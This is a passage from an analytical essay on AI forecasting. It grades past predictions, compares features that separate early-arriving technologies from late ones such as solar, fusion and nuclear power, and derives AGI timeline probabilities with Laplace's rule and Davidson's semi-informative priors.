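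Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

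By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the early solution was probably not just a 7% chance coming up. The 2016 researchers had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, about forty years later than it did. Even in January 2026, Cotra gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science from scratch by the end of the year. By August she considered the mathematical part done, though several people doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

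### Promises that came too early

Some well-known people made the opposite error and predicted advances too early. LEAP's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have warned is coming. Several of the dates those leaders gave have passed.

| Who, and when | The claim | Due | Position by late 2026 |
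|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them | 2021 | The US still has a shortage of radiologists |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, December 2024 | It is increasingly likely that AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not met; people still did better at some tasks in August 2026 |
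| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents were doing valuable work in software and science by October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general; Amodei later limited the claim to Anthropic |

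AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all four as missed. Of its five settled forecasts, the only success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win IMO gold by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. The State of AI Report's predictions have had 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses since 2018.

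Hinton's statement combined a forecast about software with advice about careers. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, so the advice was bad. The headcount doesn't show whether software reads scans better than radiologists do, because hospitals may still need radiologists for the rest of the job.

Musk did not specify a test for his claim, but "any single human" is a very demanding standard, since one person who does better than AI at one important task would refute it. He also gave a probability of about 100% that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

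Altman said only that this "may" happen, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), so his claim was hardly a firm forecast. The table's verdict on it comes from Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026). On that evidence, his claim was up to about a year too early, at least for software and science, which fits the slight over-optimism that Todd found among company leaders.

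Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. An AI company is likely to be among the first to hand its programming to AI, so a date that is right for Anthropic could be years early for a bank. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) accuses him of quietly narrowing the claim after the deadline had passed. Two of his larger predictions are still open. In January 2025 he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and in May 2025 he said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

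### Were use and economic effect late?

Hinton's case suggests that capability comes early while use and economic effect come late. The evidence from 2026 supports part of this.

In January 2026 Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas and predicted which ones AI would manage by the end of the year. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, and games were somewhat ahead. Practical organisation was roughly on schedule. Cotra could find no documented case of an AI planning a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was clearly still beyond it. She warned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

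But people also started using AI sooner than forecasters expected. LEAP's starting figure was about 4.1% of American work hours assisted by AI in November 2024. If Todd's figures use the same measure, most forecasters expected no growth in the following year, but the share rose to 5.7%. To reach the 18% that the median expert expects in 2030, the share would then need to grow by about 26% a year, more slowly than it has been growing.

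Revenue was one of the largest surprises. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even with a better estimate of $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed would have produced no more than about $19 billion.

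Most of the forecasters Todd scored were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, so the economic effect is late only compared with the forecasts of people like Musk and Amodei. AI companies can grow very fast without showing up in national statistics, because even $100 billion a year is about a third of 1% of American GDP.

Hiring may show early signs of AI's effects. In late 2025, people with no more than a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some LEAP panelists attributed the drop to AI, and others to the wider economy. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% through 2040. The median expert also expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued.

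AI capability and use have therefore both arrived earlier than forecast, while the forecast of little economic effect has held so far. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions, that forecast stays correct every year until the effect arrives, so its accuracy so far doesn't show that forecasters know when the effect will come.

### Two ways to underestimate a fast trend

AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the new pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He gives this as one of the main reasons his forecasts were too slow.

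Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every eight months for several years, then began doubling every four months. Over the next two years, it will grow 64-fold if the new pace holds, or eightfold if the old pace returns. A forecaster who assumes a six-month doubling time as a compromise will predict 16-fold growth, which is a quarter of the actual growth in the first case and twice it in the second.

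Expecting some return to the old pace was reasonable when the faster pace had lasted only about a year. Farmer and Lafond found that falling costs usually keep falling at the same rate, but they tested long trends, not recent changes in pace. Still, a forecaster who thinks the two paces equally likely should report both outcomes, eightfold and 64-fold growth, because a compromise between them poorly represents that belief.

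Todd's other mistake was to read a logarithmic trend as a linear one. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score that has risen from 2% to 4% should next be compared with a rise from 10% to 20%, and not from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, so a more convenient measure is the odds of a correct answer, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. On an invented benchmark where the odds quadruple every year, a forecaster who expects the first year's gain in points to repeat soon falls far behind:

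| Year | Actual score | Forecast from the first year's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 7.5% | |
| 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 57% | 19% |
| 4 | 84% | 24% |

The underlying progress in the middle column is steady, but the score makes it look slow at first and then sudden. Near the top, progress appears to slow again because few wrong answers remain.

This accounts for only some of the surprise on FrontierMath. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled between December 2024, when o3 scored 24%, and a year later, when the score was 41%. They then rose more than twentyfold in the next nine months. Progress there did speed up, and Todd acknowledges that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

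People who extended trend lines have had at least one clear success, in predicting AI's progress at forecasting itself. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters haven't had a chance to answer the same questions as the newest models.

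## Which features separate late technologies from early ones

Extending a trend worked well for solar costs, but it would have misled anyone who tried it on fusion, where the best experiments improved rapidly for years and no power plant followed. Forecasters need some way of telling such cases apart beforehand. If the following seven features matter, a technology that has most of them should arrive sooner than one that has few:

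- A measured quantity tied to the milestone, such as the cost of a solar panel per watt.
- Short, cheap cycles of trial and correction.
- Small repeated units instead of large single projects.
- Tolerance of early failures, so that a faulty version does little harm.
- Known component problems, meaning that engineers can list what they still have to solve.
- Growing investment or revenue along the way.
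- Freedom from outside permission, such as a licence or a safety approval.

It is easy to find a technology that fits each of these, so the cases that don't fit are more informative.

### Does the number cover the whole problem?

A measure of progress helps engineers see which changes work and forecasters see how much work remains. Fermi's team could measure how close their reactor was to a self-sustaining reaction, but the AI pioneers had no comparable measure.

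Fusion is a hard case because it had a very good measure of progress. Physicists multiply a plasma's density, temperature and confinement time to get the triple product, which rose rapidly from the 1960s to the 1990s. They use it to track energy gain, but Wurzel and Hsu describe energy gain as only one of three equally important requirements for a commercial plant. The plant also has to make economic sense and be acceptable to the public, and the triple product measures neither.

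The triple product is also an imperfect guide to gain. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, note that TFTR set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1996 with an extremely hot plasma, but JET achieved a higher gain the following year. At NIF, the triple product falls in the best shots because fuel that burns well blows itself apart sooner.

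A technology can also arrive early when nobody can measure progress toward it. Nobody could measure how close AI was to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, yet OpenAI's AI-generated solution came in September 2026, decades before researchers' median date for a result of that kind. Without a measure of progress, the arrival date is uncertain, and a forecast can be too early or too late.

### Quick trials and small units

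A solar manufacturer can try a new idea on the next batch of panels. Trying one in a nuclear plant can take ten years, according to Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?*, because it requires a feasibility study, permits, construction and start-up. At that pace, thirty years would allow only three rounds of trial and correction.

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, use similar reasoning to explain why some technologies get cheaper much faster than others as production grows. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), and sorted them by design complexity and by how much each product has to be adapted to its site or user.

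Schmidt judges complexity by whether changing one part forces changes in others. A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, and their costs have fallen fastest. Nuclear plants are complex, and biomass plants have to suit the fuel available locally.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* had already turned part of this argument into mathematics. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), a change to one component forces engineers to redesign the components connected to it, and they keep the new version only if the whole group is cheaper. After *m* attempts, the cost is roughly proportional to

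*m*^(−1/(*dγ*))

Here *d* is the design complexity, which in the simplest case is the number of components that have to change together, and *γ* is the difficulty of improving a single component. Halving the cost takes 2^(*dγ*) times as many attempts. If *γ* is 1, it takes twice as many attempts when components are independent, eight times as many when they change in threes, and 1,024 times as many when they change in tens.

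Schmidt told Roberts in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* that later work, unpublished at the time, suggested that technologies with high learning rates need a fairly complicated manufacturing process as well as a simple design. A solar panel takes hundreds of steps to make, which leaves more to improve than the five or so steps in making a stone axe.

Malhotra and Schmidt already knew which technologies had become cheap when they sorted them by complexity and customisation, and they acknowledge that researchers still need a replicable way to rate both. Unit size is easier to measure. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found that smaller energy technologies had higher learning rates, but size accounted for only a third of the variation in those rates. Technologies with cheaper units also spread faster, and unit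 cost accounted for 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Cars were the clearest exception. They are small and mass-produced but spread slowly because they needed new roads and changes in how people lived.

### Overruns on 11,011 projects

The largest body of evidence on small units comes from construction budgets. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final cost of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. They divided the projects into 23 types, including these:

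| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
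| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call a technology a "modular native" if its basic building block was modular from the start, as a solar cell is. Modular natives ran 12% over budget on average, compared with 54% for everything else.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had no way to measure modularity and labeled the four project types with the smallest overruns as modular. Pipelines, with a 14% overrun, count as modular, while roads, with 15%, do not. More than half of the projects in the non-modular group are IT projects, and without them the group's average overrun falls to about 33%.

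They also report that large overruns outside the modular group follow a distribution with an infinite theoretical average, which would make past averages a poor guide to the next project. But according to *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, a companion paper, IT is the only one of the 23 types that shows this pattern when analyzed separately.

The order of the list is more convincing than its division into two groups, because a separate dataset gives a similar order. Researchers at Boston University found that the average energy project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants had the largest cost overruns, at 102.5%, and the longest delays. *Solar a safer financial proposition than nuclear or hydrogen* (Air Quality News) reports that the sample covered 662 projects in 83 countries and that those above 1,561 megawatts were particularly expensive to complete.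 Solar carried the lowest risk (pv magazine, *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers*, 2025), though the study included only power plants larger than one megawatt.

Speed may matter as well as size. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) names both as keys to growth. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, links longer construction times to larger overruns and recommends planning slowly, then building quickly in modules. The link doesn't show that slow building causes overruns, since a dam that runs into trouble also takes longer to finish.

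All of this evidence is about building things engineers already know how to build, so it applies directly to the spread of a technology but only by analogy to its invention.

### Fission's fast start and slow power stations

The first working reactor came four years after the discovery of fission, but American nuclear power stations then became steadily more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied 107 of them in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020) and found that costs rose by about 115% each time total capacity doubled.

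Building the same reactor design repeatedly didn't make it cheaper. For three of the four designs that Americans built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest. Building sites and rules varied even when the design was standard. Indirect expenses such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules explain only part of the increase.

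Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s and at least doubled in France, but in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors take five or six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones. Liu and colleagues credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation and cheap state finance.

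Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that few outsiders have verified Chinese cost figures. If the figures are roughly right, large units don't have to be slow, and a developer can cope with needing permission as long as the rules don't change.

Fission also shows that these features depend more on the milestone than on the technology. Fermi's team could test small piles of uranium and graphite, had wartime funding and needed no commercial licence. A company building a power station uses the same physics but has none of those advantages.

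### Failures, unknowns, money and permission

If early failures do little harm, a company can sell an imperfect product and learn from its customers. A laboratory that misreads a piece of DNA can read it again, but a self-driving car that misreads a junction can kill someone. A technology can still arrive quickly when failures are dangerous. Regulators tolerate very little harm from Covid-19 vaccines because doctors give them to healthy people, but the first one won approval in less than eleven months.

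The vaccines are also the best evidence that the time needed to get outside permission isn't fixed, because regulators wanted them quickly. A technology can also be late where there are few restrictions. Arizona put few on self-driving cars, but Waymo still took years to open a driverless service there.

A technology's date should be easier to estimate when its component problems are known, because engineers can check their progress on each one. Vaccine developers had most of the parts by 2020, while self-driving car companies are still finding rare situations their cars can't handle. But nuclear engineers could list their problems and still built late, and AI could write a decent school essay by about 2023, though nobody in 2016 could have listed the steps required.

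Money pays for the next round of trials, and growing sales add the production experience that lowers costs under Wright's law. But money alone doesn't keep a technology on schedule, since self-driving cars had ample investment and were still years late. Its effect is also hard to isolate, because investors prefer technologies that already seem to be working. Revenue from customers is probably a better sign than investment, though solar's early sales depended on German and Spanish subsidies.

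### Eight milestones compared

These ratings are rough judgements based on the histories of eight milestones:

| Milestone | Arrival | Measured quantity | Quick trials | Small units | Tolerates failure | Known problems | Growing money | Free of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap solar panels | early | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap genome sequencing | early | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
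| First fission reactor | early | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Covid-19 vaccine | early | partly | partly | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cheap US nuclear power | late | yes | no | no | no | yes | partly | no |
| Fusion power plant | late | partly | no | no | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Self-driving taxis | late | partly | partly | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Human-level AI, as forecast in the 1960s | late | no | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | yes |

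If "partly" counts as "no", no feature matches all eight outcomes. Quick trials and growing funding each match seven. Small units have the most data behind them but match only five, as does tolerance of failure.

Eight cases are very few for testing seven features. If someone filled in the table by tossing a coin, there would be a 22% chance that at least one feature matched seven or more outcomes, and about a 2% chance that two did. The 2% figure would be respectable evidence if the raters hadn't known the outcomes. But people proposed these features because they had seen solar succeed and fusion struggle, and the word "partly" leaves a lot of room for judgment. Waymo's fleet and simulators arguably give it quick trials, and changing that rating would lower the quick-trials score to six.

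### Slow technologies or optimistic forecasters?

A technology is late when it arrives after its forecast date, so the cause could be a bad forecast rather than a feature of the technology. Many dates for self-driving cars were sales promises, and a company that promises an impossible date will miss it whatever the technology. Flyvbjerg's cost overruns are ambiguous in the same way, because they divide the actual cost by an estimate that may have been too low.

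Research on learning rates avoids this problem by measuring how fast costs fell, without reference to any forecast. But learning rates alone can't explain why technologies arrive earlier or later than forecast, because a forecaster who knew that solar costs fall quickly and nuclear costs don't would have been right about both.

Forecasters did not make that distinction. Models projected that solar costs would fall far more slowly than they did. For nuclear power, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that published projections assumed costs would fall by 1% to 10% with each doubling of capacity, although American costs had more than doubled each time. Climateer similarly complains that many climate models ignore learning or assume that every technology improves at the same rate. If forecasters expect modest progress from everything, technologies that improve quickly will arrive earlier than forecast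 and slow ones later. The features are then useful mainly for correcting forecasts that ignored them. Applying them to a forecast that already accounted for them would count the same evidence twice.

### AI, part by part

AI is too broad to rate as one technology, because the work ranges from proving theorems to building power stations.

| Part of AI | Measured quantity | Quick trials | Small units | Tolerates failure | Known problems | Growing money | Free of permission |
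|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| AI research | partly | partly | partly | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Robotics | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | yes | partly |
| Data centres and power | yes | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | no |
| Regulated professions | partly | partly | yes | no | partly | yes | no |

Software and mathematics look most like solar panels, because a computer can check a program against its tests in seconds and a failed proof harms nobody. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate how fast 1,757 fields of technology improve. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for managing certain network applications, and most of the fastest fields are in software.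 The method's accuracy for software is uncertain, because researchers have rarely measured software's performance directly over long periods.

Flyvbjerg's IT projects seem to contradict this, since they are also software and went over budget by 73% on average. A few extreme overruns raised that average, and only 18% of the projects ran more than 50% over budget, a smaller share than for railways. Researchers' usual explanations include unclear goals and resistance from the people affected, neither of which applies to a program judged by a fixed test. So AI could write excellent code years before a large company rebuilds its payroll system around it. Forecasts of AI's coding ability therefore need a different reference class from forecasts of companies' adoption of AI.

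AI research has the most mixed features. Funding is growing, failed experiments do little harm, and researchers can test many ideas on small models. But the largest training runs are expensive single projects, and nobody can list what AI still needs before it can do research without people. Benchmarks measure progress on tasks that researchers already know how to specify, which may be only part of the job, much as the triple product measures only part of what a fusion power plant needs. AI pioneers were in a similar position and were decades too optimistic, while forecasters of AI's progress in mathematics were decades too pessimistic. On this evidence, forecasts of when AI research will be automated should allow for both much earlier and much later dates.

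Robots come in small repeated units, which should help manufacturers cut their cost. Testing them is slower than testing software because a physical arm takes time to move and can break things. Malhotra and Schmidt's second characteristic also matters, because a warehouse can standardise its shelves but every home is different. A household robot would therefore face the same long list of rare situations as a self-driving car. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about robots, as these ratings would suggest.

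Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect data centres, which contain rows of nearly identical servers, to behave like modular natives, but don't yet have the data to test this. Building the electricity supply could take longer, depending on the source. In their figures, solar farms ran 1% over budget, transmission lines 8%, fossil-fuel plants 18% and nuclear plants 120%. A forecast date is therefore riskier if the plan relies on new reactors than if it relies on solar farms, although a data centre running on solar would also need storage or another supply at night.

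In regulated professions such as medicine and law, AI can improve as quickly as other software, but mistakes can do serious harm and someone outside the company has to approve its use. Approval can be fast when the authorities are in a hurry, as it was for the Covid-19 vaccines, but few governments feel similar urgency about licensing an AI surgeon or judge. A forecast that AI will match doctors on a diagnostic test could therefore come true many years before one that it will treat patients without a doctor.

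## What a missed date should do to a probability

Missed dates can be used to argue that today's forecast dates for AI should move later, and wrong dismissals can be used to argue that they should move earlier. Each argument depends on premises that can be checked separately.

### The argument from missed dates

1. AI forecasters missed their dates.
2. Today's forecasts come from the same process.
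3. Whatever made the old forecasts fail is still at work.
4. So today's dates are also too early.

Most of the famous missed dates in AI forecasting come from a small group of forecasters in a short period. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, leading researchers often warned against it. In 1982 *Fortune* warned of a "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and expect a useful thinking machine to follow. The same year, the AI researcher Patrick Winston worried that romantic expectations would end in disappointment. The record therefore consists of less than twenty years of bold public forecasts, followed by decades in which few experts gave dates.

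Today's forecasts probably don't come from the same process. Simon and Newell extrapolated from a handful of programs, while current forecasts often come from large surveys, trend lines and panels whose members give probabilities and expect to be scored. Some habits may have survived, such as choosing a waiting time that sounds reasonable. But if the process were the same, forecasts should still be mostly too early, and they aren't. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 review of 64 settled AI questions, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too fast. In 2022 and 2023, language models improved faster than most experts expected, according to Planned Obsolescence.

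Some of the causes of past missed dates remain, but not all. AI pioneers had far too little computing power and few methods for learning from data, and neither is true now. But they also had no way to measure how far they were from general intelligence, and there is still no agreed measure. Company leaders still have reasons to promise early dates.

It is therefore reasonable to discount a sales promise, and probably a forecast that AI will soon transform the economy, but not forecasts of benchmark scores, where most of the recent errors underestimated progress.

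### The argument from wrong dismissals

1. Experts dismissed technologies that arrived soon afterwards.
2. Experts who now call transformative AI distant are in the same position.
3. Whatever misled the earlier experts is still at work.
4. So transformative AI may arrive sooner than they say.

Experts have made such mistakes, though the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright are less clear than people usually make them. Aird's objection is that chosen stories can't show how common the mistakes are. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. A writer who wants four mistakes could find them whether the experts were right 99% of the time, which leaves ten mistakes, or half the time, which leaves 500. *Failures in technology forecasting?* contrasts this with picking four dismissals at random. If experts were right 99% of the time, all four would be wrong only once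 in 100 million tries.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Failures in technology forecasting?* that chosen examples are more informative when there are few cases to choose from. If there have been about 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aircraft both took almost everyone by surprise, then the next one has at least roughly a 2% chance of doing the same. This estimate doesn't depend on how often experts are wrong in general.

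Today's experts are in a somewhat different position from Rutherford, because most of them don't dismiss advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving before 2039, about twice the chance Fermi gave a chain reaction. Nuclear weapons also surprised people because governments kept the work secret. Aird thought in 2020 that AI research was too open for the comparison to work well, while Kokotajlo expected the research to become more closed before the most important advances.

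The causes of wrong dismissals probably still exist. People can still make the mistake Gwern describes, of giving up on a technology because one route to it looks blocked, and experts still use words such as "remote" without giving a number. One commenter on Aird's post pointed out that a badly communicated forecast can mislead listeners as much as a wrong one.

The conclusion is only that transformative AI *may* arrive sooner, which is easy to accept. It is a reason to keep some probability on early dates, but it doesn't show that the median date should move.

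### The forecaster and the technology

A missed date is evidence about the person who gave it and, separately, about the technology. Suppose fifty people predict that household robots will be common by the end of 2026, and the robots are still rare then. All fifty forecasters lose some credibility, but the robots' continued rarity is only one piece of evidence about the technology. It lowers the technology's chances by as much as it would have if nobody had made a prediction.

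A listener can calculate how much credibility a forecaster loses after a missed prediction. Suppose the listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, whose predictions come true 70% of the time, or a poor one, whose predictions come true 20% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the forecaster is good falls from 50% to 27%, and the chance that the next prediction comes true falls from 45% to 34%. After three misses in a row, those chances are 5% and about 23%.

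If a forecaster turns out to know nothing, the listener should return to the estimate they would have made without the forecast, which could be earlier or later than the forecaster's date. Moving the date later makes sense only if the forecaster's dates are usually too early, as when a project's date slips at every revision.

Successful predictions raise credibility in the same way. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews lists people who bet their careers on AI becoming extremely important, and admits thinking at the time that this was a bad bet. Their success is evidence of good judgement about AI's importance, though it doesn't show they can predict dates. A list of people who became influential also leaves out those whose bets failed, much as a list of wrong dismissals leaves out the correct ones.

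### Ten years without arrival

To forecast a technology's arrival, we estimate its hazard rate, the chance that it arrives in the next year if it hasn't already. Suppose someone believes this rate is either 1% or 10% a year, with equal probability. The chance that the technology doesn't arrive within ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, at the lower rate and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, at the higher one.

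If ten years do pass without arrival, Bayes' rule gives the new weight on the faster rate:

(0.5 × 0.349) / (0.5 × 0.349 + 0.5 × 0.904) ≈ 0.28

At the start, the chance of arrival within ten years was 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 9.6%, or about 37%. After the missed decade, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 0.28 × 65% + 0.72 × 9.6%, or about 25%, which is a third lower but still not small.

| Years without arrival | Weight on the 10% rate | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
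|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 10 | 28% | 25% |
| 20 | 13% | 17% |
| 30 | 5% | 13% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% |

Each missed decade lowers the probability by less than the one before, because less weight remains on the faster rate. The probability never falls below 9.6%, because 1% a year is the slowest rate this person considered. Someone who ends up with a much lower probability must have thought from the start that the rate might be much lower.

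The calculation also assumes the true rate is constant. For a project with a known amount of work left, the chance of completion can rise as time passes. A bridge two years into construction is more likely to open within the next year than it was when work began.

### Laplace's rule

Choosing exactly two possible rates is artificial. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace instead treated every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first trial. After *n* trials have all failed, the chance that the next one also fails is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next *m* all fail is

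(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, *n* is 70 in 2026, and the chance of success in the following ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

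The answer depends on the length of a trial, and a year is an arbitrary choice. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquakes in ten years. Treating the decade as one failed trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. The paper recommends a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. If nothing has happened in a period *T*, the chance that nothing happens in a further period *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For the next decade, this gives a 50% chance of an earthquake and a 12.5% chance of AGI. The AGI figure barely changes because seventy years is a long record.

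### Years or effort?

Counting research effort instead of years changes the answer much more. Suppose the decade from 2026 brings as much research effort as all the years before it. If the past counts as 70 units of effort, the next decade adds another 70, and the chance of success is 70/141, or about 50%.

A comment on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* reaches a similar answer by counting people. If the number of people interested in AI's arrival date grows exponentially, about half of everyone who ever wonders about it will do so during the last doubling period before AI arrives. Someone who assumes they are a random member of that group should therefore expect AI fairly soon.

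But if total effort doubles every decade, the effort calculation gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving in each decade, no matter how many decades have already passed without it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejects this way of counting because, with effort growing exponentially, a forecaster would be just as confident after a thousand years of failure.

Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, prefers to count each 1% increase in the total effort so far as one trial. This allows for diminishing returns, because the same amount of work counts for less as the total grows. A doubling contains about 70 of these increases. If effort had doubled every decade since 1956, there would have been about 490 failed trials, with 70 more in the next decade. Laplace's rule then gives a 70/561 chance of success in that decade, or about 12%, the same as when each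 year counts as a trial.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule also gives AGI far too high an initial probability. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson points out that the same reasoning would give a building that has stood for one month about even odds of coming down within another month. The rule leaves out prior knowledge that buildings usually last for years and that ambitious research usually takes a long time.

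Davidson includes that knowledge by choosing a lower chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the real record begins, and a first-year chance of 1/300 raises the number of earlier failures to 299. If the first-trial chance is 1/*N*, the chance of success within *m* more trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

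| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance in the first ten years, from 1956 | Chance in the ten years from 2026, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI sharply reduce its probability for someone who expected quick success, but hardly change it for someone who expected AGI to take centuries. In Davidson's analysis, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 comes mainly from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would be very hard, rather than from the failures since.

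The first-trial chance matters more than any other input, and Davidson considers his evidence for it weak. He used several reference classes:

- Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields pursued and achieved took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from that list, he derived a cautious estimate of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50.
- Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1/130.
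- Mathematicians solved notable open conjectures at a rate of about 1/170 a year, in data from before AI began solving them.

He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. At 1/300, it would take 299 years of research to reach even odds of success.

The start date matters less than it seems. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, but technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that those years should count for little. If each year is weighted by the pace of technological or economic progress, the years before 1956 add only about 140 to 220 trials. In Davidson's 2021 calculation, those trials lower the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

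His main results for AGI by 2036 vary more with what counts as a trial:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the most computing used to develop one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

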